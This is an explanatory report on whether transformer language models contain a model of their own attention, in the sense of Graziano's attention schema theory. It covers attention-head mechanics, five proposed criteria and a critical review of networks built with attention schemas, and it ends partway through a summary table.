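# Do transformers model their own attention? Components that read or regulate other attention heads

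## What are attention heads, and what is an attention schema?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer's attention heads are small units that move information from one word of a text to another. Some heads act on other heads, either by changing which words a later head draws information from or by canceling an earlier head's output. Later layers sometimes compensate when an experimenter removes a head, and engineers have built modules that predict attention before the network computes it. In neuroscience, Michael Graziano and his colleagues developed attention schema theory, which holds that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, to help control that attention. This report is about whether any part of a transformer is an attention schema.

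### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. Only the heads carry information between positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the current position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest logits are the most likely to come next.

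*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Many later language models, including GPT-3, keep only the decoder.

Each layer adds its output to the vector at a position, so at any depth the vector equals the original token embedding plus everything that earlier layers wrote there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. In a standard transformer, one head can influence another only through this channel. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write in directions that do not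 overlap and not affect each other, and a later head can read exactly the direction in which an earlier head wrote. What a component writes stays in the stream until another component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

### How a head computes

At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and gets three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the position's query with the key of every position it may look at. It divides each product by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the result is the attention score for that pair of positions. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head's result is the average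 of the values under those weights. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and training stalls.

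As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head with d = 4 processes the text "The dog slept" and its query at "slept" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (4, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 2) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials of the scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is (0.60, 1.58). A fourth learned matrix turns this short vector into one the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at the position of "slept". Saying that the head "looks at" or "attends to" the dog is shorthand for the weight of 0.67.

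Now suppose an earlier component changes the key of "The" so that its score rises from 0 to 2. The weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. "Dog" loses more than a third of its weight even though its score hasn't changed, because more weight on one position in a head leaves less for the others.

A language model has to predict each token from the ones before it, so its heads must not use later tokens. The network sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. With this causal mask, the head at "dog" can divide its weight only between "The" and "dog". The mask also means that a new token never changes the vectors at earlier positions. Text-generation software can therefore cache the keys and values of past tokens and compute only the new token's vectors at each step. Each new token's query can differ, but it uses the same cached keys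 and values. Anything that regulates attention in an unmodified transformer can therefore affect only later layers, at its own position or at positions to the right.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues rearranged this arithmetic and found that a head consists of two separable parts. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, W_QᵀW_K, called the QK circuit. It determines the attention scores, and therefore which tokens the head attends to. The value and output matrices likewise matter only through their product, W_OW_V, called the OV circuit. It determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token.

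Because of this separation, a researcher can run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. Elhage and colleagues studied small attention-only models, which leave out the feed-forward networks, and ignored normalisation. In these models, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

The separation also limits what one head can do, which causes a sort of bug in the same small models. If a head looks back from "in" or "at" to an earlier "keep" and raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because what the head writes depends on the token it looked at, and the token it looked from affects only how strongly it writes.

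For the question of self-modelling, the split distinguishes two ways one component can affect another head. It can change the vectors from which the head forms its values, which alters the content the head moves, or the vectors from which the head forms its queries or keys, which alters the routing (which positions pass information to which others). When a later head uses an earlier head's output to form its queries, keys or values, researchers call this composition.

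### Tools for taking a network apart

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with its average, or with the value it had on another prompt. The resulting change in behaviour shows what depended on the component, either directly or through later components. The direct effect is what the component adds to the logits without passing through any later component, and it is easy to isolate because the residual stream is a sum. A head that works by redirecting later heads may have almost no direct effect but still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

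The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which next tokens already score highest there. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a vector from the model as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used such features to explain attention scores. A score is the product of a query side and a key side, so writing both as sums of features splits the score into contributions from pairs of features. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the French for 'The opposite of "small" is', which the model completes with "grand". The heads that turn "small" into "large" responded to features for "opposite" on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side.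 When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to produce synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect. These interventions provide causal evidence, but only for one prompt. Kamath and colleagues also note that the method explains the score for one pair of positions at a time, while the attention pattern depends on competition among all the scores. They had no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects.

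### Attention schema theory

In Graziano's theory, attention is a physical process and the attention schema is a description of it. Webb and Graziano (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, define attention as a competition among signals for the brain's limited processing resources. A signal can win because the stimulus is bright or sudden (bottom-up) or because it is relevant to current goals (top-down). The winning signal grows stronger and so has more influence on memory, decisions and movement.

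The schema leaves out nearly all of this machinery, including neurons and the inhibition between them. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, lists what it should contain: whether a stimulus drew attention or the brain directed it, how widely and intensely attention is focused, whether a distractor is drawing it away, and how attention is likely to affect memory and action. If a person attends to a hamburger, the information about the hamburger belongs to a separate visual model.

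The name comes from the body schema, the brain's working model of the body. Its model of the arm includes the arm's shape, its joints and how it will move on command, but not where the muscles attach. The model can also be wrong. After an amputation, it may persist as a phantom limb. If something pushes the hand towards a cup and the schema fails to register the push, the next reach goes too far and may knock the cup over. The model can differ from the arm because the two are separate, and Graziano expects the same of attention and its schema.

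The theory gives the schema two main uses. One is control. Graziano borrows the engineering principle that a controller works better with a model of what it controls. The evidence is indirect, because it treats a person's awareness of a stimulus as the sign that the schema has registered attention to it. Webb and Graziano cite a 1997 experiment by McCormick in which a cue on one side of a screen meant that the target would probably appear on the other side. Participants who were aware of the cue could shift their attention away from it. When they were unaware of it, their attention stayed on the cue's side and their performance suffered. This result may not require a schema, since people who do not know where the cue was cannot follow a rule about it. That explanation does not apply to the second experiment they cite, by Tsushima and colleagues (2006), in which participants did a letter task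 while irrelevant dots moved at the edge of the display. The dots disrupted the task most when their motion was too weak for participants to notice. Still, a mechanism that suppresses distractors only above a certain strength would produce the same result without any model of attention.

Graziano goes further and argues that any animal able to direct its attention from within must have some form of attention schema. This doesn't seem to follow, because simple feedback can steer a process without modeling it. If control alone proved that a model was present, every network that adjusted its own routing would count as having an attention schema.

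The other use is social. A model of attention helps to predict what others will do, because what an animal attends to is a good guide to its next action. Webb and Graziano give the example of someone on safari who should get back in the car because a lion is paying close attention to them. According to the scoping review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Graziano's earlier work with Sabine Kastner proposed that the same machinery computes information about other people's awareness and one's own.

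Graziano offers this as a theory of consciousness, which is disputed. On his account, people who report a subjective experience are reporting the contents of the schema, which seems immaterial to them because it omits the mechanism. Critics such as Rosenthal, and Brown and LeDoux, object that this explains why a brain claims to be conscious but not why it is conscious. Dennett and other illusionists, who hold that subjective experience as people describe it does not exist, complain that Graziano shares their view but will not admit it; he prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion". Others ask why the model should be of attention in particular. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, recommend attention self-modelling as a test target for AI systems but do not claim that it suffices for subjective experience. Whether a system has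 an attention schema is a functional question that does not depend on how the dispute about consciousness ends. Normandale and colleagues quote a definition of the schema from a 2023 report by Butlin and colleagues on consciousness in AI: "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention".

### One word for two processes

"Attention" means different things in transformers and in attention schema theory, so the theory doesn't apply to transformers just because they use attention. A head distributes weight over positions through a softmax, and the competition for that weight is confined to one head at one position. Even the base 2017 transformer had eight heads in each attention block, each with its own pattern, and a token that one head ignores may get most of the weight in another. In the theory, signals compete across the whole system, and the winner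 gains influence over memory, decisions and action together. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adds that transformers spread attention over their context without the capacity limit behind inattentional blindness, the failure to see a conspicuous object while attending to something else. Graziano uses this blindness to show how closely awareness follows attention in people.

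A head can give a position a large attention weight and still move almost no information from it if the value vector there is close to zero.

None of this rules out an attention schema in a transformer. Routing changes from one input to the next, and a network could in principle carry a simplified description of it. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) presents a transformer with such a module built in. To find one that ordinary training produced, a researcher would have to identify a component that represents attention compactly, predicts it, helps control it, and can misrepresent it.

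## What would make a component a model of attention rather than a part of it?

A head's query helps to determine where the head looks, so anyone who knows the query knows something about the attention pattern. But the query is part of the attention mechanism and doesn't describe it. A model of attention would be an internal state, such as a direction in the residual stream, that stands for attention and can differ from it. Five criteria make this distinction testable:

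1. Target: the state carries information about where heads attend, beyond the information those heads fetched.
2. Compactness: the state is much simpler than the attention patterns it describes.
3. Prediction: the state gives attention before the network computes it, or without computing it.
4. Control: changing the state changes later routing accordingly.
5. Possible error: the state can misstate attention, and control then goes wrong in the matching way.

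The list is a working interpretation of attention schema theory, not an established standard. Compactness comes from Graziano. Target, prediction and control come from Butlin and colleagues, who define the schema as a predictive model that represents attention and enables control over it. The error test comes from philosophers, notably Fred Dretske, who asked what it takes for one thing to represent another.

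### Information about attention

Almost anything can meet the target criterion if the standard for "information" is low enough. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a permissive usage, common in machine learning, on which a state represents whatever it varies with. On this usage, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and every layer above an attention head represents the head's attention, because the head's output depends on which tokens it attended to.

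A better test varies where a head attends while keeping the content it retrieves fixed. Suppose "dog" occurs twice in a text and a head computes the same value vector for both occurrences. An ordinary head outputs a weighted average of value vectors but not the weights, so its output is the same whichever occurrence it attends to. If a later state still differs between the two cases, it carries information about where the head attended, not just about dogs. That information can't have come from the head's output, so it must come from elsewhere, such as the features that shaped the head's query.

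The information also has to be in a form that later components can use. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity even though the brain needs several more stages of processing to extract it. Researchers therefore often test whether a linear readout can recover the information. This precaution matters for attention because the residual stream contains the ingredients of the attention scores. A powerful enough decoder could compute the attention pattern from those ingredients, so its success would not be evidence that the network itself represents the pattern.

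A model of attention needs to be compact partly because space is limited. A transformer with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 attention patterns at each position. After 1,000 tokens, each pattern has 1,000 weights, so there are about a million numbers, far too many to list in a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions. *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) adds that although psychologists distinguish many kinds of attention, the brain only needs to model the general features that matter for behaviour, much as a city map can be useful without closely resembling the city. In a transformer, a compact state might indicate that heads are mostly attending to a quoted passage, without specifying which heads or how strongly.

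This is the easiest of the five criteria to relax. A component that kept an exact copy of every attention pattern and used it to plan later routing would still have a model of attention, though Graziano would hardly call it a schema.

### Prediction and the thermostat

A thermostat might switch the heating on when a room falls below 19 °C and off when it reaches 21 °C. The radiator stays hot after the switch-off, so the room overshoots to 22 °C. A more elaborate controller could contain a simulation of the room that includes how fast the room loses heat and how long the radiator takes to cool. It would calculate the temperature ten minutes ahead and switch the heating off at 20 °C. It could also calculate what would happen if the heating stayed on for another hour, without actually leaving it on.

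Both devices regulate the room's temperature, but only the second predicts it. The thermostat does quite well on the other criteria. Its sensor carries compact information about the temperature, and changing the reading changes the heating. The reading can also be wrong, as when a lamp next to the sensor keeps the heating off and the room gets cold. Without the prediction criterion, a thermostat would count as having a model of the room.

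To meet the prediction criterion, a component needs a state that corresponds to the attention about to occur and varies with it from one text to another, as the output of a learned score predictor does. Acting before the attention occurs is not enough. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes how a cow keeps its blood warm. One mechanism in the brain responds once the blood has cooled, but when icy air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold sooner, and the blood temperature rises without falling first. A fixed connection from cold skin to extra heat could do this without representing the cow's future blood temperature. Similarly, a transformer could learn to dampen attention to a token that usually attracts too much of it, without representing how much attention the token is about to receive.

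There is also a philosophical reason to ask for prediction. Smoke is a sign of fire but does not represent it, and *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) proposes that a representation should be able to stand for something that is absent. A prediction does this because the attention it describes has not happened yet.

### The good regulator theorem

Graziano and colleagues argue that a controller works better with an internal model, citing Conant and Ashby's paper among other works. The paper's title suggests a stronger claim, that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. If that were true in the ordinary sense of "model", good regulation of attention would prove that a model of attention existed.

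The theorem itself is modest. A system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, which they measure by the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by more often taking the action whose outcome is more common overall, so it is not optimal. If the overall split between two outcomes goes from 60/40 to 70/30, for example, the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. In any given state, then, all the actions that an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. The simplest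 optimal regulator therefore takes one fixed action in each state, and R is a function of S.

In the theorem, "model" means only that function. A device that heats a room when it is cold and cools it when it is hot has such a function, so it counts as a model of the room even though it predicts nothing. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models even in this sense, but only because they are unnecessarily complex.

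John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of the original good regulator paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He points out that a regulator that simply copied the system's state as its output would qualify as a model, however complicated the system was. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state, so it has nothing to infer. Wentworth drops this assumption and gives the regulator only observations from which it could infer the state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it reconstructed the state and acted on it, but it might produce the same actions in another way. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, agree that the original paper does not prove what its title claims. They add that artificial life researchers have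 built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model.

Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. The regulator must receive information in two stages and keep some of it from the first stage until the second. The problems it could face in the second stage must be varied enough that any difference in what it should believe about the system matters for at least one of them. Under these conditions, an optimal regulator that stores no more than it needs has to store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it learned in the first stage.

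A language model's situation is somewhat similar, because it stores keys and values of limited size before later tokens determine what information is needed. But training does not guarantee optimal decisions or minimal storage. Also, the model mainly has to keep track of the text, so it would need to store something about its own attention only if good choices later depended on where its heads had attended earlier. Wentworth's result gives a reason to look for a model of attention but does not prove that one exists.

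Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which is broader but has a weaker conclusion. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can always interpret the internal states of such an agent as beliefs about its environment that change with its input. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on which states the observer decides are acceptable. A thermostat has beliefs in this sense, and so would any part of a transformer that kept attention within bounds. Because this interpretation is available for every regulator, we can't use it to decide which regulators contain a model.

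### What a state can still change

An accurate description of attention might have no effect on anything. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish information that a system could use from information that it does use, and a researcher can establish use only by intervening. The intervention has to change later attention in a way that fits what the state describes, since random damage to the residual stream also disturbs attention. For example, suppose a state keeps later heads from attending again to a passage that earlier heads have already covered. If a researcher edits the state, later heads should attend less to whichever passage it now indicates.

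The order of computation limits what such a state can control. For example, a state that forms in layer 10 of a 32-layer model at the 50th token might describe what the heads in layer 5 attended to. Layer 5 has already run at that token, so the state cannot change the attention it describes. Within the same forward pass (one run through all the layers), it can affect only the heads in layers 11 to 32. A person's attention to an object, by contrast, can last long enough for the brain to monitor and adjust it. A transformer's model of attention would have to be either a record of what earlier heads attended to that guides later heads, or a forecast of what later heads will attend to that changes their inputs before they run.

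When the model generates text one token at a time, the state can also influence attention at later tokens. The cached keys and values of layers 11 to 32 at the 50th token come from a residual stream that includes the state, so heads in those layers can read it when the model processes the 51st token and every token after that. The state still can't reach the heads in layer 5 through the cache, because the keys and values stored there depend only on layers 1 to 4. It can reach the early layers only through the text. If the state affects which token the model produces, that token becomes input to the first layer and can influence every head.

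So a state in layer 10 can be part of a continuing feedback loop with the heads above it, but it can regulate the heads below it only through the model's output. Timing also complicates the prediction criterion, because any state that forms early enough to predict a head's attention also forms early enough to cause it. For example, the features that go into a query "predict" the resulting attention pattern very well because they help produce it.

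### How a model of attention could be wrong

The error criterion helps distinguish a forecast of attention from a cause of it. If a researcher edits a head's query, the head attends elsewhere, and the edited query fits the new pattern as well as the original query fitted the old one. A query can be unhelpful, but unlike a model of attention, it can't be wrong about where its own head attends.

Many philosophers think that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Dretske uses function to explain how error is possible, which Feser (2010) illustrates with a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody has pushed the button. If a ring meant whatever causes it, the faulty bell's ring would mean "someone pushed the button or the wiring failed", and it would never be wrong. The ring is wrong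 because the bell's function is to indicate that someone is at the button.

People gave the doorbell its function. In Dretske's theory, as Stich summarises it, learning by conditioning can give a function to a state inside an animal. If the state happens to indicate something, and conditioning connects it to a movement for that reason, then indicating that thing becomes the state's function. Training could likewise give a state in a transformer the function of indicating attention, if it strengthened the state's influence on later heads because the state tracked attention.

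How later components respond to a state also helps determine what the state is about. David Papineau's essay *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses suit leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, and they determine what the calls mean. After a false eagle alarm, the monkeys still look up, which would be the right response if there were an eagle. Baker and colleagues make a similar point with glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer receives as much visual information as before but at first reaches to the left for an object on the right.

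The state that keeps later heads off a covered passage would be wrong if it indicated passage A when earlier heads had covered passage B. Later heads would then avoid A, which no head has covered yet, and go over B again. A researcher could produce this mismatch by editing the state, but finding it on unusual texts without editing would be better evidence, because it would show that the state sometimes misrepresents attention in normal operation.

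Graziano and colleagues expect errors in the brain's schema to weaken the control of attention but not abolish it. They cite an experiment in which people's attention to a stimulus was about as strong on average whether or not they were aware of it, but fluctuated more over time when they were unaware. They concede that other explanations are possible. In a transformer, unsteady attention alone would be poor evidence of a faulty model of attention, since many kinds of damage could cause it. A specific mistake like the confusion of A and B is harder to explain in other ways.

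Work on neural networks already uses similar tests. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) both ask whether a state carries information about a property, whether the network uses that information, and whether the state can misrepresent the property. Harding proposed similar criteria for language processing in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that misrepresentation should not be a criterion, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's behaviour by itself. That may be right for representation in general, but the misrepresentation test has a more specific use for attention, because so many of the states that carry information about attention also produce it.

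### Does the rest of the system need access?

A component could meet all five criteria even if only one later head uses its state. On a lenient reading of the theory, that is enough, because the component does the regulating job of an attention schema. On a strict reading, the model of attention must also be available to the rest of the system, including the processes that produce reports.

Graziano's writings support the strict reading, because a model confined to one small circuit could not produce the reports of awareness that Webb and Graziano attribute to the schema. The access need not involve deliberate reflection, since Graziano says in *Illusionism Big and Small* that the model of attention is not an explicit or volitional thought.

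Every later layer at a given position in a transformer receives the same residual stream, so access in the bare physical sense is easy to achieve. A strict reading of access has to require that many different components actually use the state, and that the model's statements about its own attention depend on it. Normandale and colleagues suggest perturbing a candidate state and checking whether both the model's priorities and its reports shift in predictable ways. The perturbation is essential because a language model can learn to talk fluently about attention from human writing without consulting any internal state.

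The comparison with the body schema supports the lenient reading. Graziano and colleagues note that people can put some parts of their model of the arm into words while others remain implicit, and the implicit parts still belong to the model. So whether a component models attention shouldn't depend on whether the network can talk about it. The strict reading matters for the further claim that the component does everything Graziano thinks an attention schema does in people.

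## What does a network do when an attention schema is built into it?

Several research groups have given neural networks a model of their own attention and compared them with networks that lack one. The designers know where the model is and what it should describe, so the five criteria can be tested on a known example. All of the groups report benefits, but it is hard to tell whether these come from modelling attention or from something else that came with the model, such as an extra input, more memory or a constraint that made the network simpler.

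### A spotlight and a map of its position

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small network by trial and error to play a game of catch. A ball falls through a 10 × 10 grid of pixels in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down, and the network has to move a paddle under it. At every step, each pixel has a 50% chance of turning black, which hides the ball almost completely, except inside a 3 × 3 window called the attention spotlight. The spotlight starts on the ball, and the network has to keep it there by moving it one pixel at a time. The network gains half a point for each step with the ball inside the spotlight and loses half a point for each step without it, so perfect tracking earns 5 points. It gains 2 more for a catch and loses 2 for a miss.

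The attention schema is a second 10 × 10 grid that the network receives as input. It is blank except for a 3 × 3 black square at the spotlight's current position, and it contains nothing about the ball. After 150,000 training games, networks with this grid scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking and 0.8 out of 2 for catching. Both scores dropped sharply when the researchers blanked the grid in trained networks. Networks that never had a working grid reached only about 0.4 for tracking.

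One objection is that the grid supplied information the other networks lacked. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the picture already shows the spotlight's position, as the one patch without noise, and that 100 more inputs could just as well have slowed learning. But the clean patch is not so easy to identify, because nine random pixels include at most one black pixel about 2% of the time. The spotlight could be in more than 50 places, so on average a frame contains at least one other patch that looks like it. Memory of earlier frames could help, but the network would have had to learn to use it this way. The experiment shows that a small network controls its attention much better when it receives the position of its attention directly. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one with more training, might learn to control its attention without this input.

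The grid also shows only where the spotlight is now. The researchers argue that the network learned the predictive part of the schema, such as how the spotlight moves and what follows when it covers the ball, and that this part is implicit in its weights, but they did not test for it separately. They also did not test the network with a wrong grid, since the grid was always either accurate or blank. Moving the black square two columns to the right would have been more informative than blanking the grid, because a network that uses the square to locate the spotlight should then steer the real spotlight too far to the left.

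### Leaving the network to build its own

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) used a similar game but let the network move the black square separately from the spotlight. The square started at the spotlight's position, and at each step the network chose one of three downward moves for each. The reward did not require the two to stay together. This network had no memory of earlier frames.

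| Condition | Tracking (max. 4) | Catching (max. 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Network moves the square freely | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| No square after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| No square during training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The network relied on the square. To find out whether the square tracked attention, Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to work out the spotlight's position. These networks were right 61% of the time from the square alone, compared with 40% when the square moved at random. (The random figure is far above the 1.6% chance level because the square starts at the spotlight and both move down together.) They were right 60% of the time from the picture alone and 81% from the picture and the square together. The square was often in a different column from the spotlight,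 so it gave the network partial information about its attention rather than a copy, but this worked as well as the copy did.

The researchers then varied the noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight is black, the spotlight is easy to see, and moving the square at random did little harm. The harm was greatest at 50% noise, and the square added most to the picture at 25%, so its usefulness roughly followed how much the network needed it. This is evidence against the idea that any extra input would have helped, because the input was the same size at every noise level. However, only one network was trained at each level.

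Two other explanations are possible. The network had no memory of earlier frames, so it could have used the square to carry any useful information from one step to the next. The trained network also kept the spotlight on the ball nearly all the time, so a square that tracked the ball would also have shown where the spotlight was. Piefke and colleagues count the square as an attention schema because it contains information about attention, which is the permissive standard. A stricter test would check whether the square follows the spotlight or the ball in games where the spotlight is no longer on the ball.

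### Predicting attention and editing it

The spotlight in these games is much simpler than attention in a transformer. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, used attention with queries, keys and values, and trained groups of agents to cooperate. In one task, the agents moved around to keep ghosts out of view, and in another, two agents cleaned a maze together. The study compared attention alone with four ways of combining it with a recurrent network, which keeps information from one time step to the next. The recurrent network came before attention, after it, alongside it, or in an arrangement based on attention schema theory. In that last arrangement, the recurrent network predicts the final output of the attention mechanism and produces a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the attention scores, switching some of them off.

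The arrangement based on the theory did best, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. Attention alone is a poor baseline because the recurrent network adds parameters and memory. The other combinations are fairer baselines because they also contain a recurrent network. The researchers also tested several variants of the theory-based design. In the ghost task, the two best designs were the original and a variant that sent the prediction straight to the part of the network that chooses actions, although the researchers say only the original controls attention. In the maze task, the original did best. No variant kept the mask but dropped the prediction, so it is unclear whether learning to predict attention helped.

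The recurrent network's target is the output of attention, so a good prediction could reflect what attention retrieved but not where it was directed.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted this design to a transformer with six attention heads that sorts images into two categories. It works as follows:

1. The transformer computes attention scores and applies them to the image as usual.
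2. A recurrent network processes the result.
3. One set of layers takes the recurrent network's output and predicts the final attention.
4. Another set of layers takes the same output and produces a mask, which sets some of the original scores to zero.
5. The transformer applies the remaining scores to the image and classifies it.

Training gives a weight of 0.95 to classifying the image and 0.05 to predicting the final attention. Networks with this module classified images about as well as networks without it.

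The layers that make the mask never receive the prediction from step 3, so a wrong prediction would not change where the network attends during that pass. If this network has a working attention schema, the schema is the state of the recurrent network, on which both the prediction and the mask depend.

### Recognising another network's attention

Farrell and colleagues were mainly interested in the social use of a schema. They recorded attention scores from one network (the sender) while it classified images, and made a shuffled copy of each recording. A second network (the receiver) then had to learn to tell real recordings from shuffled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Only the receiver's final layers were trained, and the rest of its weights stayed frozen.

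| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the receiver helped somewhat, but one in the sender helped much more. Farrell and colleagues suggest that when a network learns to predict its own attention, that attention becomes more regular and so easier for other networks to recognise. They cite earlier work by Premakumar and colleagues in which networks that learned to predict their own internal activity became simpler and needed fewer parameters. If this is right, much of the benefit comes from regularization, in which the extra training goal changes the attention itself and the network need not use a model of it afterwards.

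The mask may be an even simpler explanation. For senders with a schema, the recordings contained the scores after masking had set some of them to zero. The other senders had no mask. Shuffling scatters the zeros, which could make a fake recording easy to spot. Testing a sender with a mask but no self-prediction would have settled this, but the experiment did not include one.

The researchers checked whether the module helped merely by making the network more complex. They retrained both kinds of network on a second image task instead of the attention task and found no significant difference. But the check had little statistical power, and it doesn't address the mask, which matters only when the attention scores are themselves the data.

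In a further experiment, two networks coloured in an image together. Their reward rose with each new pixel and fell when they chose the same pixels in the same turn. The average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had a schema, 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without schemas. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the schema made the network more predictable to its partner, but a network that colours few pixels is easy to avoid even if it is unpredictable.

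Normandale and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write, in their 2026 review, that built-in attention schemas have consistently improved performance on cooperative tasks. Two of the four studies they cite, by Wilterson and Graziano and by Piefke and colleagues, involve a single agent and no cooperation, and in the study by Liu and colleagues the advantage was marginal. Normandale and colleagues sensibly suggest examining the internals of these small networks next, to check whether they use the model of their own attention to understand others.

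### Compressing the attention scores

*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* puts the schema inside the attention calculation itself. After a layer has computed its attention scores, an encoder compresses them into a short vector. The module replaces this vector with the closest entry in a learned "codebook", which has between 64 and 1,024 entries depending on the task. A decoder then reconstructs the scores from that entry, and the layer adds the reconstruction to the original scores before the softmax. Training minimises

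L = L_task + 0.01 (L_recon + L_VQ)

where L_recon is the error of the reconstruction and L_VQ keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codebook entries.

A perfect reconstruction would double every score. In the earlier example with "The dog slept", doubling the scores changes the weights from 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12, so the head concentrates more on "dog". An ordinary head could learn to do this with larger queries. Anything new the module contributes must therefore come from errors in the reconstruction, which pull the scores towards the patterns the codebook can express.

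The researchers trained image classifiers from scratch, with and without the module, and those with the module generally learned faster and reached higher accuracy. Some of the largest gains came when one network had to do two tasks on the same images. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 96.7% on pictures of triangles and from 63.2% to 73.2% on questions about simple shapes, but it barely changed on eye disease images (83.44% to 83.46%). These figures are for the best of three ways of telling the module which task to do. With another, accuracy on the eye images fell to 75.6%. Results were also mixed on images altered to fool the network. On one standard set of photographs, the module made the network more vulnerable to a simple one-step attack.

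Size doesn't explain the gains on images, because the researchers widened the ordinary networks until both kinds had almost the same number of parameters. Regularization might explain them. Forcing the scores through a small codebook limits how finely they can respond to noise, and a similar bottleneck elsewhere in the network might help as much, but the researchers didn't test one. Their comparison on language tasks is less fair. They added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and kept all the pretrained weights. In the ordinary model, they reset the last layer to random values. The module's advantage on these tasks, such as 62.4% against 58.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, may just reflect the better starting point.

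The codebook offers some evidence about what the module represents. A network that had to label both everyday objects and house numbers used different entries for the two tasks, but the researchers detected no difference in the entries used across eight tasks on similar eye images. The entries could equally well represent different ways of attending or different kinds of image.

### The five criteria applied

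Even these purpose-built modules don't clearly meet all five criteria.

| | Target | Compactness | Prediction | Control | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilterson and Graziano | Yes | Yes | Not in the grid; perhaps in the weights | Yes | Not tested |
| Piefke and colleagues | Unclear: may track the ball | Yes | Not tested | Partly: random moves do harm | Square often differs from spotlight; effect not tested |
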